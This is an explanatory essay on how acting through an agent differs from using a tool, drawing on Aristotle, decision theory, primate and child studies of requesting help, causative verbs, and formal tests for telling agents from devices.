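# Instruments and Agents as Means: How Acting Through Another Mind Differs from Using a Tool

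## Means, ends, tools and helpers

An end is what someone acts to achieve, and a means is whatever helps to bring it about. Many means are mindless things, such as a hammer, a gauge or a light switch. Others are agents, such as a messenger who knows where a letter has to go and finds his own way there. A thing and an agent may bring about the same result, but they differ in what the person relying on them can predict, how much she must leave to them, whose act the result is and what she owes them. Philosophers of action, decision theorists, economists and lawyers have each worked on parts of this difference.

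### Doing one thing by doing another

In everyday speech, a means is a tool or a resource. Philosophers often use the word for what a person does with the tool. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* (2013), means are actions, intentions, choices or decisions, and flicking a switch is a means to lighting a room because it causes the light to come on. The two usages are compatible, since a person who uses a switch as a means also flicks it, and a person who uses a messenger as a means also asks or pays him to go.

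A means can serve an end by causing it, but there are other ways. Playing one measure of a sonata is part of playing the sonata. Registering for a conference meets a precondition for attending it, and a vaccination prevents an illness that might have spoiled the school year. A means only needs some chance of helping.

The word "end" is also ambiguous, since it can mean an action (lighting the room) or a state of affairs (the room being light). The difference hardly matters when you flip a switch yourself, but it matters when somebody else could flip it, because the room is equally light whoever does it, while the action belongs to one person or the other.

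Philosophers of action distinguish basic from nonbasic actions. *How to Perform a Nonbasic Action* (Kelley 2022) describes a basic action as one that people perform "just like that", such as winking or raising an arm. People perform a nonbasic action by doing something else as a means to it, as when they vote by raising an arm or illuminate a room by flipping a switch. In an example from Donald Davidson, retold in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Action*, a man flips a switch, turns on the light and unknowingly alerts a burglar. Davidson held that these are three descriptions of a single bodily movement, and that the man acts intentionally only under the first two. He concluded that "we never do more than move our bodies: the rest is up to nature". Joel Feinberg used the term "accordion effect" for the way an act stretches to include its consequences.

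That description fits wiring, but it fits poorly when the man asks a colleague to turn on the light, because the rest is then up to the colleague. Kelley takes it to be part of the concept of action that an action of mine has to involve me as its subject. Your laughing therefore cannot be my action, however much control I have over it, although making you laugh can be.

Philosophers have nonetheless counted other people among the means for as long as they have written about means. In *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle held that we deliberate about means and not about ends. A doctor takes healing as given and reasons backwards to what would produce it, then to what would produce that, until he reaches something he can do now, and he begins there. If he finds that a necessary step is impossible, he gives up the search. Aristotle counts as possible whatever our own efforts might bring about, which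 he says in a sense includes what our friends' efforts can bring about, "since the moving principle is in ourselves". The doctor's reasoning may therefore include what a druggist or an errand boy would do and still end in something the doctor does himself.

Acting through another person depends on a different sort of belief from using a tool. Davidson explained an action by a desire for some end together with a belief about how the action would achieve it. In a stock example, Larry goes to Gus the barber because he wants a haircut and believes he can get one there. Unlike a belief about a switch, which is about circuits, Larry's belief is partly about what Gus can do and is willing to do.

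### The rudder and the look-out

Aristotle also gave the classic statement of the contrast. In *Politics*, he wrote that some instruments are living and others lifeless. A ship's pilot has a lifeless instrument in the rudder and a living one in the look-out man, "for in the arts the servant is a kind of instrument". He added that a servant takes precedence over all other instruments.

Aristotle explains what a living instrument has that a rudder lacks by imagining tools that could do their own work, "obeying or anticipating the will of others", like the legendary moving statues of Daedalus or the tripods of the god Hephaestus, which walked into the assembly of the gods by themselves. If shuttles wove and plectrums played the lyre with no hand to guide them, master craftsmen would not need servants, and masters would not need slaves. Craftsmen and masters need people because people can obey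 and anticipate, and ordinary tools cannot. A rudder only passes on the pilot's push, whereas a look-out can shout a warning about a rock that the pilot has not seen.

Aristotle drew this contrast while defending slavery. He then defined the slave as a living possession, and in the next chapter he argued that some people are slaves by nature, for whom slavery is "both expedient and right". He mentioned contemporaries who thought the rule of masters over slaves was contrary to nature and therefore unjust, and he conceded to them that men enslaved in war need not be slaves by nature.

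Aristotle's own remarks are hard to reconcile with his defence of slavery. He claimed that the natural slave shares in reason enough to follow it but does not have it. Yet he also wrote that the master need only know how to order what the slave must know how to carry out, and cookery was one of his examples. A cook who carries out an order for dinner reasons from an end to the means, which Aristotle elsewhere calls deliberation, so the slave was useful because he had the capacity that the theory denied him. The observation about the rudder and the look-out does not depend on anyone being born to serve, so one can keep it and reject the conclusion about slavery. Calling the look-out an instrument does not settle whether or when it is wrong to use a person as a means.

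### Three ways to the airport

In *Belief in Intelligence*, Yudkowsky (2008) imagined visiting a distant city where a friend drives him to the airport. He can't predict whether the friend will turn or go straight at each crossing, but he is confident that they will arrive. If we replace the friend with a hired driver and add two ways of making the trip without a driver, the example shows most of the differences between a tool and a helper.

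A traveller can get from her hotel to the terminal by riding an unmanned cart that runs on a rail, driving a car herself, or hiring a driver.

A cart on a rail gets to the airport because somebody laid the rail that way. Nothing in the cart represents the airport, and if the builders had run the rail to the harbour, the cart would have gone there. A traveller driving a car has both the destination and the route in mind, and the car turns where she turns the wheel. A hired driver has the destination in mind himself. If a road is closed, he takes another, because he is trying to reach the airport and the road was only a means of getting there.

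The friend also chooses the route, which changes what the traveller has to know. To use the cart she needs to know where the rail ends, and to drive the car she needs to know the way. Yudkowsky lists what she needs to know about the friend, none of which would let her predict a single turn: that he wants her to make the flight, that he is a good enough planner to get there, and that he knows the city well enough.

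Finally, the driver responds to what his passenger says and to what he takes her to want. A car she drives herself also responds to her in a sense, but only to the movements of her hands. If she tells the driver that her flight leaves an hour earlier than she had thought, he may take a different road even though she has not mentioned the route. He may ask which terminal she needs. Unlike a cart, he may also notice that she is desperate and double the fare.

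The driver represents the destination, chooses the route and responds to the passenger. Other means have only some of these three features.

A homing missile corrects its own course to the target, so nobody else picks the route, but in the "fire and forget" type the operator's part is over at launch. It is harder to say whether the missile represents its target, because a signal in its seeker tracks the target and philosophers disagree about how much more than tracking representation requires. The Pentagon's classification avoids this question by depending on who selects the target. According to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023), a weapon counts as autonomous if, once activated, it can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. Homing munitions steer themselves but count as only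 semi-autonomous, because an operator has selected their targets. Some autonomous weapons still allow an operator to override them, so a means may select its own target and yet remain open to correction.

A guide dog is nearly the reverse. Its handler knows where they are going, say to an airport, and tells it when to turn. The dog follows her commands and steers round lampposts and prams, but it need not know what an airport is. It may want praise or a biscuit. The handler reaches her destination because the dog, in pursuing its own small goals, leads her past the obstacles.

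A clerk who processes applications from a checklist knows what the list is for and can answer an applicant's questions, but the list determines every step. As long as he follows it, any other literate person doing his job would produce the same result. He is as much an agent as the driver, but the applicant hardly relies on his agency.

### User, instrument, agentive means, delegate

Four terms help distinguish these cases. The user is the one who has the end, whether she operates a thing to reach it or acts through an agent. An instrument is a mindless means. It represents no goal, and what it contributes depends only on its mechanism and how the user operates it. An agentive means is an agent whose own choices bring about the user's end. It represents either that end or another goal whose pursuit serves it. A delegate is an agentive means to which the user has knowingly left a task or a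 decision.

The cart and the car are instruments and the hired driver is a delegate, but an agentive means need not be a delegate. If the traveller gets lost in her own car and follows an airline crew's minibus, its driver's choices bring her to the airport. He represents that destination, but she has given him no task and he may not know she is there. The clause about "some other goal" covers helpers such as the dog, and also Gus, who may care about the price of a haircut and not at all about Larry's hair.

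The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* describes a very broad sense in which anything that enters into causal relations acts on other things. By that standard, the rudder is an agent too. In the usual, narrower sense, agency is the capacity to act intentionally, which most theorists explain by states such as desires and beliefs that represent how things are or are to be. Some philosophers find this too demanding and argue that simple organisms act without representing anything. Philosophers also disagree about dogs. Davidson thought that only creatures with language have the relevant attitudes, while others would attribute them to an animal whenever doing so best explains its behaviour. Researchers have proposed formal tests for telling agents from devices. The definition of an agentive means follows the narrower sense in requiring a represented goal, but it leaves open which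 animals or machines have one.

### Expected utility

Choosing between means usually involves uncertainty, and the standard way to reason about that is expected utility theory. As set out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*, it starts from acts, which the decision-maker can choose; states, which she does not control but which affect what happens; and outcomes. Each outcome gets a number, its utility, for how strongly she prefers it. The expected utility of an act is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, with each weighted by its probability if she chooses that act:

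EU(A) = Σ P(outcome, given A) × U(outcome)

The theory's advice is to choose the act with the highest expected utility.

Suppose the traveller drives herself and can take either the ring road or a tunnel. The ring road is slow but reliable, and she gives arriving that way a utility of 5. If the tunnel is clear, she arrives with time to spare, which has a utility of 10. If there is a jam, she misses her flight, which has a utility of 0. She puts the probability of a jam at 0.6.

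EU(ring road) = 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 5 = 5

EU(tunnel) = 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4

So she should take the ring road. The encyclopedia's example uses the same numbers for a walker deciding whether to carry an umbrella. The sizes of the gaps between utilities matter as well as their order. If the three outcomes were worth 4, 8 and 2 to her, she would rank them exactly as before, but the tunnel would have the higher expected utility, at 4.4 against 4.

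Expected utility is the prevailing theory of how to choose means to one's ends, though it has rivals. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on those rivals, *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022), lists four problems for the theory: infinite or unbounded values, goods that cannot easily be compared, imprecise probabilities, and aversion to risk.

Suppose the traveller has her original utilities and can hire a driver who hears the traffic reports before he reaches the fork. He takes the tunnel when it is clear and the ring road when it is not, so the trip is worth 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 10 = 7 to her before the fare. If the fare reduces her utility by 1, she is left with 6 and should hire him. But if he charges by the kilometre, he may take the ring road whatever he hears. If the probability of this is q, hiring him is worth 6 − 2q, which beats driving herself only if q is less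 than one half. The jam and the driver's motives both enter the calculation as probabilities, but only the driver's choice might change if she offered a tip.

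## Using a person as an object, as an agent or as someone to address

A passenger asleep in the bottom of a small sailing boat helps to steady it, and a sack of sand of the same weight would do so just as well. If the wind picks up and the skipper wakes her to ask her to sit on the windward side, her weight still steadies the boat. But she moved there because she understood what he asked and agreed to it, and she can move again as the boat heels without another request.

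Whether a user acts through a mind therefore depends on both what the means is and how he uses it. The sleeping passenger is an agent, but she is not an agentive means of steadying the boat, since none of her choices helps to steady it. The skipper uses her as an instrument. He cannot use the sack of sand as an agent, because it cannot respond to a request to move to windward.

A user can also combine the two. In *The emergence of intentional communication as a problem-solving strategy in the gorilla*, Gómez (1990) retells an episode from Wolfgang Köhler's early experiments on ape intelligence. Köhler hung a goal from the ceiling, and the standard solution was to push a box underneath it. One chimpanzee that had failed to do this took to leading the human observer by the hand until he was under the goal, then climbing on him to try to reach it. The man then served the same purpose as a box,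 but the chimpanzee didn't have to push him into place, because he came along when it took his hand.

### A gorilla learns to ask

In the 1980s, the psychologist Juan Carlos Gómez studied Muni, an infant gorilla being raised by hand at Madrid Zoo. *The Emergence of Eye Contact as an Intersubjective Signal* (Gómez, 2010) compares how she learned to use objects with how she learned to use people.

She made steady progress with objects. To reach the latch of a door, for instance, she would lean a pole against the wall and climb it, looking back and forth between the pole, the wall and the latch while she groped for a stable position. Her first attempts at using tools all failed, but five months later about 90% of her attempts succeeded.

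Her way of using people changed more than her results did. At 13 months she tried to push and pull them where she wanted them, as if they were objects. By 20 months she gently suggested the movement and waited for the person to carry it out. At 29 months she also made eye contact while leading people, or just their hands, to the right place. Yet at every stage people helped her less than 40% of the time. Gómez explains that they had been willing to help from the start, even when she dragged them about clumsily, much as adults are with children. They also kept refusing the same things, such as forbidden food or a researcher's notebook. He concludes that a tool's response depends on the user's skill, while a person's depends on "her will and assessment of the situation".

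Muni's early successes show that a user can depend on someone's mind while handling him as an object. When she dragged someone towards a door and he opened it, he did so because he could see what she wanted. He was already an agentive means, although Muni does not seem to have left anything up to him yet. She came closer to treating him as a delegate when she learned to wait.

Eye contact did change how people refused. Before Muni used it, people who did not help her mostly did not respond. Afterwards they were much more likely to tell her no with their faces, voices and hands, and some fastened the latch more tightly. Gómez uses this to argue against the suggestion that she had merely learned a useful cue, as a rat learns to press a lever only when a light is on. Eye contact did not get her what she asked for any more often, so she cannot have learned to make it through that reward. He thinks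 she was signalling that she was making a request, and that she could do this without an elaborate theory of other minds.

Muni was only one gorilla, the people around her were unusually attentive, and the argument excludes only one kind of reward. As Gómez points out, a clear refusal lets her know whether to repeat the request, change it or give up, so she might have learned to look people in the eye to get that information. Even so, she would have learned something about people that does not apply to poles, which cannot refuse a request.

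Human infants also seem to want more from a helper than the thing they asked for. Gómez cites work in which 12-month-olds pointed to ask for an object. If the adult looked at the wrong object but happened to hand over the right one, the infants typically repeated the request, as though they wanted the adult to understand them. He also reports that infants' development of tool use does not correlate with their development of intentional communication, which would be surprising if asking for help were just tool use with a person as the tool.

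### Children and an adult in the room

Phillips, Gómez and colleagues (1995), in *Treating People as Objects, Agents, or "Subjects"*, applied the procedure from the work with primates to young children, some of whom had autism. Each child wanted an object that was out of reach, and an adult was present. The researchers did not tell the child how to get the object, and they analysed the child's strategies by how the child used the adult.

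Muni's three stages show what the categories in the title mean. A child who climbs on an adult uses him as an object. If she pulls his hand towards the shelf and then waits, she relies on him to act, and so treats him as an agent. If she also looks him in the eye, she addresses him as someone who can take in a request, which is what the researchers meant by treating him as a "subject".

Phillips and her colleagues found that fewer of the children with autism treated the adult as a subject and more used object-centred strategies. This group difference does not describe every autistic child. Gómez later wrote that some autistic children take adults by the hand much as Muni did but do not coordinate the gesture with eye contact.

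These children use the adult as an agent, not as a tool like a hammer. Suppose a boy puts his father's hand on a jar and waits. He has picked out the one person in the room who knows how to open jars, and he leaves his father to open it. On the definitions given earlier, the father is an agentive means and very likely a delegate, whether or not the boy looks at his face.

The study's third category depends heavily on eye contact, which is a doubtful sign that one person is addressing another. People address each other without it by telephone and in the dark, and blind people do so routinely. Autistic and non-autistic people may also differ in how they sense, perceive and move, and the philosopher Janette Dinishak argues that these differences may leave non-autistic people unable to understand some autistic people as acting for reasons. For example, an autistic girl who tugs at a sleeve while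 looking at the floor may be making a request that a non-autistic observer does not recognise. An observer who counts only eye contact would then mistake her different way of addressing someone for a different attitude towards them.

The gorilla study does not answer this objection. It shows at most that eye contact can be a way of addressing someone, not that anyone who avoids it is treating the other person as a thing. The finding that infants repeated their requests suggests a better test, which would not depend on eye contact. An adult could misunderstand a child, hand over the right object by apparent accident, and see whether the child still tries to make herself understood.

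### "Broke" and "caused to break"

Adults also distinguish between kinds of causation when they describe events. English speakers can say that a girl broke a vase, using one verb for both the causing and the result, or that she caused the vase to break. Many linguists hold that the single verb suits only direct causation, while the longer phrase can also describe indirect causation.

Wolff and Gentner (1996), in *What Language Might Tell Us About the Perception of Cause*, tested this with animations in which one marble rolled into a second, which rolled into a third. They invented verbs so that their 20 student participants could not rely on habits with real ones. Participants chose between, for example, "the blue marble fendled the green marble" and "the blue marble made the green marble fendle", or rejected both. When the two marbles had touched, participants chose the single verb 78% of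 the time and the longer form 20% of the time. When a third marble had come between them, the figures were 8% and 63%. Participants were also more likely to count what happened as one event if the marbles had touched, but only 24% did so, compared with 3% if they had not.

*Larry Caused the Car to Stop, But the Model Didn't Notice* (Butnaru, Creanga and Dinu, 2026) gives approximate figures from further experiments that Wolff published in 2003, which it uses as a human baseline for testing language models. When nothing came between cause and effect, people chose the single verb about 58% of the time and the longer form about 38%. When something did, they chose the longer form about 85% of the time and the single verb about 5%. For example, if Sara pushes a door, we can say either that she opened it or that she caused it to open. If she opens a window and a breeze blows the door open, she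 caused the door to open but didn't open it.

The number of links in the chain does not explain all of this. Schwenkler and Sievers's *Cause, 'Cause', and Norm* describes another of Wolff's examples, in which people preferred to say that a girl "broke the vase" if she threw a ball straight at it, but that she "caused the vase to break" if she bounced the ball off her foot and it hit the vase. In both cases a ball travels between the girl and the vase. The thrown ball seems to count as part of what she does, perhaps because she aims it, while the ball that bounces off her foot seems to count as something that comes between her and the vase.

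Breezes and balls have no will, though, so these examples do not show whether a willing person counts as an intermediary in the same way. An earlier study by Ammon (1980), which Wolff and Gentner describe, comes closer to testing this. Children and adults heard a sentence and chose one of three pictures. One showed a character bouncing a ball, another showed a character pointing at someone else who was bouncing it, as if directing her, and the third showed two characters watching a ball bounce. For sentences with a single verb, both age groups preferred the character who bounced the ball herself. The longer form produced mixed choices. Ammon tested only three verbs with every type of sentence. She also compared doing something oneself with directing another person to do it, but did not compare a human intermediary with an inanimate one.

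Some real verbs let a speaker leave out the helper. Wolff and Gentner give the example "Nixon bombed Cambodia", although aircrews with minds of their own dropped the bombs. When they replaced the first marble in their animations with a hand, physical contact no longer determined which form people chose. They suggest that a person's intention, or her role in starting the chain of events, may make a distant effect seem direct. But this does not work for every verb. If I ask a colleague to open the door and she does, it would be strange to say that I opened it. Whether Nixon or I would be responsible for the result is a separate question from which verb sounds right.

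The pattern extends beyond English. Bohnemeyer (2019) compared descriptions of short clips in several languages, including Russian, Swedish and Yucatec. In most of them, the strongest predictor of whether people accepted a compact description was whether anything came between cause and effect. Japanese and Korean were exceptions. Muentener and Lakusta (2011) note that adults' wording also depends on whether the actor is animate and whether the action is intentional.

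Another explanation, proposed by Baglini and Bar-Asher Siegal (2025) in *Modelling linguistic causation*, is that the choice of wording depends on whether a given cause belongs to a set of conditions that together suffice for the effect. One could extend their idea to people, since an order to a disciplined air force comes closer to guaranteeing its result than a favour asked of a colleague does. This might explain the difference between the bombing and the door, but it would need testing.

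The word "cause" also conveys blame. Schwenkler and Sievers gave participants a story about a receptionist who runs out of pens. On a seven-point scale, participants agreed more strongly that a professor "caused the problem" if he was not allowed to take her pens (5.32) than if he was (3.70). Permission made no clear difference to how strongly they agreed that he "took a pen" (5.82 against 5.97). Someone who says that a landlord caused his tenants to leave may therefore be blaming him, and may have no view about how many people he acted through.

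### Hammers, hands and ladders

Rissman and Majid (2019), in *Agency Drives Category Structure in Instrumental Events*, studied what English speakers treat as an instrument. They showed 43 British speakers 50 short videos, with red circles around the participants they wanted mentioned, and recorded how each person described them. They then grouped the videos statistically by how similar the wording was.

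Rissman and Majid had expected people to treat hands and tools differently, since a tool is useful partly because it extends the body's reach. But people described a man knocking over a music stand with his hand in much the same terms as a woman slicing a baguette with a knife. They also used similar wording for a woman hitting a box with a pen, even though the box was hardly affected. The videos least like tool use had no living agent. In one, a train rolled into a red car, which moved a truck. The red car passed on a push, as a hammer does, but nobody was using it to do anything. Rissman and Majid conclude, for English only, that speakers group instruments mainly as extensions of someone who acts intentionally.

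None of the ten types of video showed one person getting another to do something for her. Everyday English suggests that a helper would not fit easily in the same category as knives and hands. "With" introduces an instrument in "she opened the window with a pole" but a companion in "she opened the window with a friend." The verb "use" can more readily take a person as its object, but it doesn't distinguish the sleeping passenger from the one who moves to windward. "She used her brother to reach the jam" could mean that she stood on his back or that she sent him to the cupboard.

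People distinguish between handling someone and asking him, and they find it natural to treat what a person aims and controls as part of her own act. But how they behave and speak is an unreliable guide to who did the work. Muni handled the man she dragged to the door as an object, yet he used his own judgement, and "Nixon bombed Cambodia" leaves out the crews who found the targets. If the distinction is meant to predict what a means will do when the door is locked or the target has moved, one has to examine the means itself rather than the user's manner or the speaker's verb.

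## How to tell an agent from a device

In 1890 the psychologist William James proposed examining the means itself by putting something in its way. Iron filings near a magnet fly straight towards it. If someone covers the poles with a card, the filings press against the card and stay there, although they could reach the magnet by going round the edge. Romeo also heads straight for Juliet when nothing stops him, but if a wall goes up between them, he climbs it or finds another way to reach her. With the lover, James wrote, "it is the end which is fixed, the path may be modified indefinitely". The filings follow a fixed path, so they reach the magnet only if nothing blocks it.

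James also compared air bubbles with a frog at the bottom of a pail of water. If someone inverts a jar full of water over them, the bubbles rise and lodge under its base, while the frog explores until it swims down and out under the rim. This is a harder test than a simple obstacle because the frog must move away from the air to reach it. Even a stream gets round boulders, but it never climbs a ridge to reach lower ground on the other side.

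James thought that pursuing ends by choosing means was the mark of a mind, but he knew of difficult cases. If a physiologist puts acid on the right knee of a headless frog, the right foot wipes it off. If he then amputates that foot, the left one often wipes it off instead. Some physiologists concluded that the spinal cord was acting for a purpose, since a simple mechanism would not switch to a second means when the first failed. But a frog with a backup reflex that starts whenever acid stays on the skin would behave in the same way. One such switch is therefore not enough to show purpose, and James's test does not specify how many would be enough, or what it is to have an end.

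### The intentional stance

The philosopher Daniel Dennett approached the question by looking at how people predict things. He introduced the idea in *Intentional Systems* (1971) and set out three strategies in *True Believers* (1981). Someone who takes the physical stance reasons from what a thing is made of and the laws of physics, as a cook does when she predicts what will happen to a pot left on the burner. Someone who takes the design stance assumes that the thing will work as its makers intended. Almost anyone can tell when an alarm clock will ring without knowing whether it has a spring or a battery inside, but predicting what the clock will do when filled with liquid helium requires the physical stance.

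To take the intentional stance toward a thing is to treat it as a rational agent. You work out what it ought to believe, given what it could have observed, and what it ought to want. Then you predict that it will act to satisfy those wants, given those beliefs. Dennett held that having beliefs and desires is just being reliably predictable in this way. On his view, someone who says that a hired driver represents the airport as his destination means that she can predict him much better by supposing that he wants to get there and knows the city. She need not be guessing at a sentence stored in his head.

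This looks too easy to satisfy, an objection Dennett raised himself. If we suppose that the lectern in his lecture room believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to stay there, we can correctly predict that it will stay put. Dennett replied that this gives us no new predictive power, since we already knew the lectern would do nothing and chose the belief and desire to fit. He was more willing to attribute beliefs and desires to a thermostat, whose behaviour we can predict by supposing that it wants the room at a certain temperature and believes the room is too cold.

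Bennett (1993), in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, thought this too generous and proposed a stricter rule, the unity condition. We may explain behaviour by wants and beliefs only if this unites episodes that would otherwise have nothing in common. Suppose a sea creature waves its tentacles and brings them to its mouth whenever it detects a trace of a certain chemical. A desire for food would explain nothing here, because one kind of stimulus always produces one kind of movement. But a fox may dig, stalk or tip over a dustbin, prompted by different sights and smells. These episodes have little in common except that each time the fox could do something to get food and did it. Bennett also allowed for mistakes. A fox that pounces on a rustling leaf still fits the pattern, because the situation resembles others in which there would have been a mouse.

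The unity condition also explains why the distinction helps someone choose a means. If a single trigger accounts for everything a thing does, she can predict its behavior from the trigger without having to think about goals.

### Weighing one hypothesis against the other

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turned the choice between stances into a calculation for any system that receives inputs and produces outputs. A device hypothesis is a rule that maps inputs directly to outputs, such as "if there is a wall in front, turn left". An agent hypothesis combines a goal with a model of the environment and assumes that the system usually takes the action that best serves the goal, with some chance of error at each step.

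There are many possible rules and many possible goals, so the observer gives each a weight in advance. She then works out how probable the observed behaviour would be under each rule and takes the weighted average, M(device). She does the same for the goals to get M(agent). If she started out thinking that an agent and a device were equally likely, Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives

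P(agent, given the behaviour) = M(agent) / (M(agent) + M(device))

Suppose a traveller gets into a vehicle with a closed cab. She cannot see whether there is a driver inside or only a mechanism with a fixed programme. Few such vehicles have drivers, so she starts with a probability of 0.1 for "agent". On the way the vehicle meets three blocked roads, and each time it takes the shortest detour to the airport. At each barrier it could have turned left, turned right, gone back or stopped. She has no idea which of these a mechanism would do, so on the device hypothesis she gives the shortest detour a probability of 0.25. She thinks that a driver who was trying to reach the airport would take it with a probability of 0.9, since he might not know every street. If what happens at one barrier does not affect the others, then

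P(three detours, given a device) = 0.25³ ≈ 0.0156

P(three detours, given an agent) = 0.9³ = 0.729

P(agent, given three detours) = (0.1 × 0.729) / (0.1 × 0.729 + 0.9 × 0.0156) ≈ 0.84

Each detour multiplies the odds that the vehicle has a driver by 0.9/0.25, or 3.6, so the probability rises from 0.1 to 0.29, then to 0.59 and then to 0.84. If the vehicle did anything other than detour at a fourth barrier, the probability would drop to 0.41.

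The result depends heavily on the figure of 0.25. If the traveller learned that the manufacturer had installed a table of the best detours for this route, she would expect a device to take the shortest one about as often as a driver would. The three detours would not be evidence either way, and her estimate would return to 0.1.

Orseau and colleagues tried their method on a triangle moving around a small grid with walls and four coloured balloons. In their model, a device reacts only to what is in the next square and to the triangle's last move, while an agent tries to reach one of the balloons. When the triangle ran in circles for 25 steps, the odds were more than 100 million to one in favour of a device. When it went straight to the magenta balloon, the odds were more than 900 to one in favour of an agent. It still looked like an agent when it took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon, though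 36 would have been enough, because a device was unlikely to get there at all.

In another trial the triangle seemed to set off for one balloon and then go to a different one. The method classified it as a device when the researchers assumed that an agent keeps the same goal, but as an agent when they allowed for an occasional change of goal. A triangle that moved at random was classified as a device with a probability of 0.92, although neither hypothesis explained its path well. The method has no third category for such cases. Because the experimenters could steer the triangle along any path, the results show only which description fits the path, not what produced it.

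### Changing what the actions do

Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, object that a method like that of Orseau and colleagues considers only what a system actually does, so it may mistake a rock for an agent if the rock happens to be exactly the right size to block a pipe. They add that the method works poorly when a system has only a few possible behaviours, because a list of them is about as short as any description in terms of goals.

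By one criterion, an agent is a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects. A policy is the rule that connects what a system observes with what it does. A rock in a pipe would stay the same size if the pipe were wider, but a firm that sets its price to maximise profit would change that price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price.

Kenton and colleagues illustrate the test with a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and otherwise on the left. The floor is icy, so the mouse ends up where it meant to go with probability 0.75 and otherwise slides the opposite way. If it heads right, it gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7, compared with 0.3 if it heads left.

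A mouse that wants the cheese should therefore head right, but a mouse that always turns right would do the same. To tell them apart, the experimenter moves the cheese so that it is usually on the left and gives the mouse enough trials to learn this. She can also change the ice so that the mouse usually slides the opposite way from where it aims. A mouse that wants cheese on the right should then aim left. If the mouse adapts to these changes, it was choosing its direction because of where that direction led.

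Further changes can reveal the mouse's goal. If the experimenter hands out cheese at random, wherever the mouse ends up, and the mouse stops adjusting to the ice, then it cared about its position only as a means to the cheese. If she instead carries the mouse to a square regardless of what it does, and its choices still change whenever she moves the cheese, those choices can't be attempts to get the cheese. Kenton and colleagues prove that a procedure built from such experiments correctly identifies decisions and goals, given several assumptions, among them that agents choose the best available policy and can respond to each change. The last assumption matters in practice, because a driver who heads for a closed tunnel when nobody has told him about the closure doesn't respond to the change but is still an agent.

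The blocked roads were a weak version of this test, since a manufacturer can foresee a barrier and build in a response. The traveller would learn more if someone reversed the vehicle's steering. A human driver would go the wrong way for a while and then adjust, while a mechanism that issued fixed steering commands would not adjust.

The two approaches can disagree. Orseau and colleagues discuss the network in the Go program AlphaGo that proposes moves without looking ahead. A mechanical description of it would be mostly a huge list of numbers, but "it wants to win" describes it very simply. Kenton and colleagues would generally not count a trained network as an agent once its training is over, because it no longer adapts. If the rules changed so that the player with less territory won, the network would still play for more. Treating it as an agent does no harm to its opponent in an ordinary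 game, but would mislead someone who hoped to use it for the new game.

### How strongly behaviour points to a goal

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, measure how much evidence a system's behaviour provides that it is pursuing a particular goal. They express the goal as a utility function, U, and ask how well one could predict the system by assuming that it pursues U with some degree of competence. To avoid assuming anything more, they find the most random policy that achieves each possible level of success. Entropy is a measure of randomness, so these are called maximum entropy policies. They then choose whichever of these policies best predicts what the system does. Maximum entropy goal-directedness, or MEG, is the amount by which its predictions improve on guessing:

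MEG(π, U) = max over π* of E[ Σ ( log π*(D, given what is known at D) − log(1/n) ) ]

Here π is the system's actual policy, and π* can be any of the maximum entropy policies for U. The sum runs over the system's decisions, D, and n is the number of options for a given decision. E is the average over what the system actually does.

In their example, a mouse finds cheese to its left or right with equal probability and goes towards it 80% of the time. The policy that best predicts the mouse also goes towards the cheese 80% of the time. The log probability it assigns to the mouse's choice averages 0.8 × log 0.8 + 0.2 × log 0.2, or about −0.50. Guessing gives log 0.5, or about −0.69, and the mouse's score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that moved at random would score 0. One that always went towards the cheese would score 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two options, and so would one that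 always ran away from it, since this is just as unlikely to happen by accident.

A driver who takes the shortest of four routes nine times out of ten, where the other three are equally bad, scores about 0.95 out of a possible 1.39 at each barrier. A cart on a rail scores 0 however reliably it arrives, because it only ever has one option. MacDermott and colleagues also found that the score falls as a goal becomes easier to achieve. When they enlarged the target area in a small grid from one square to as many as four, the best policy for reaching it became less distinctive. Similarly, if nearly every road in a city leads to the airport, a vehicle's arrival there is poor evidence that anyone was trying to reach it.

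The score depends on which goals the observer thinks to test. A driver who takes a passenger the long way round will score low on the goal of getting her there quickly but high on the goal of increasing the fare. Any system that always does the same thing in the same circumstances gets the maximum score for the "goal" of doing exactly what it does, which is the same problem as with the lectern. MacDermott and colleagues avoid this by letting the observer define goals only in terms of the effects of actions, not the actions themselves. They describe MEG as a measure of evidence and point out that a lack of evidence for a goal does not show that the system has no goal.

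### A thermostat, a missile, a dog and a firm

The criteria disagree about the thermostat. It switches the heating on when the room is too cold and off when it is warm enough, so by MEG it can look as purposeful as the mouse that always finds the cheese. Orseau and colleagues place it "on the knife edge", because "if the temperature is low, start heating" is about as simple as "keep the room near this temperature". It fails the causal test of Kenton and colleagues, because if someone replaced the heater with a cooler, an existing thermostat would still switch it on in a cold room. Its designers would have built it differently had they known, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat together with the process that created it as an agent. But the designers finished their work before the householder bought the thermostat, so for her it is an instrument.

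Dennett starts with a simple thermostat, which would work equally well if someone connected it to a water tank or a train, so there is little reason to say that it has beliefs about heat. He then imagines giving it an eye that can recognise shivering people, some geography so that it can work out that Winnipeg in December is probably cold, and the ability to shop around for fuel. Each addition makes it harder to imagine the device doing any other job, until it is reasonable to say that it has beliefs about the room it heats. If the device could also notice that the heater was making people shiver and switch the heater off, it would pass the causal test as well.

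An older definition of purpose belongs to the same tradition as homing weapons. *The Birth of Cybernetics* traces this definition to the Second World War, when Norbert Wiener and Julian Bigelow tried to build a machine to predict where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell arrived. The machine was not a success, but it led Wiener to think of purposeful behaviour as feedback that keeps reducing the gap between the current state and the intended one.

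By that definition a homing missile has a purpose, and it would also score highly on MEG if the goal were to get closer to its target. But a simple one would not find its way around a hill. If a mechanic crossed the wires to its fins, it would steer away from the aircraft, unless it had an autopilot that could learn how the fins respond. A heat-seeking missile may also follow a flare, which suggests that it was tracking heat rather than aircraft. By the causal test, the operator who fires a simple missile is using an instrument that steers itself.

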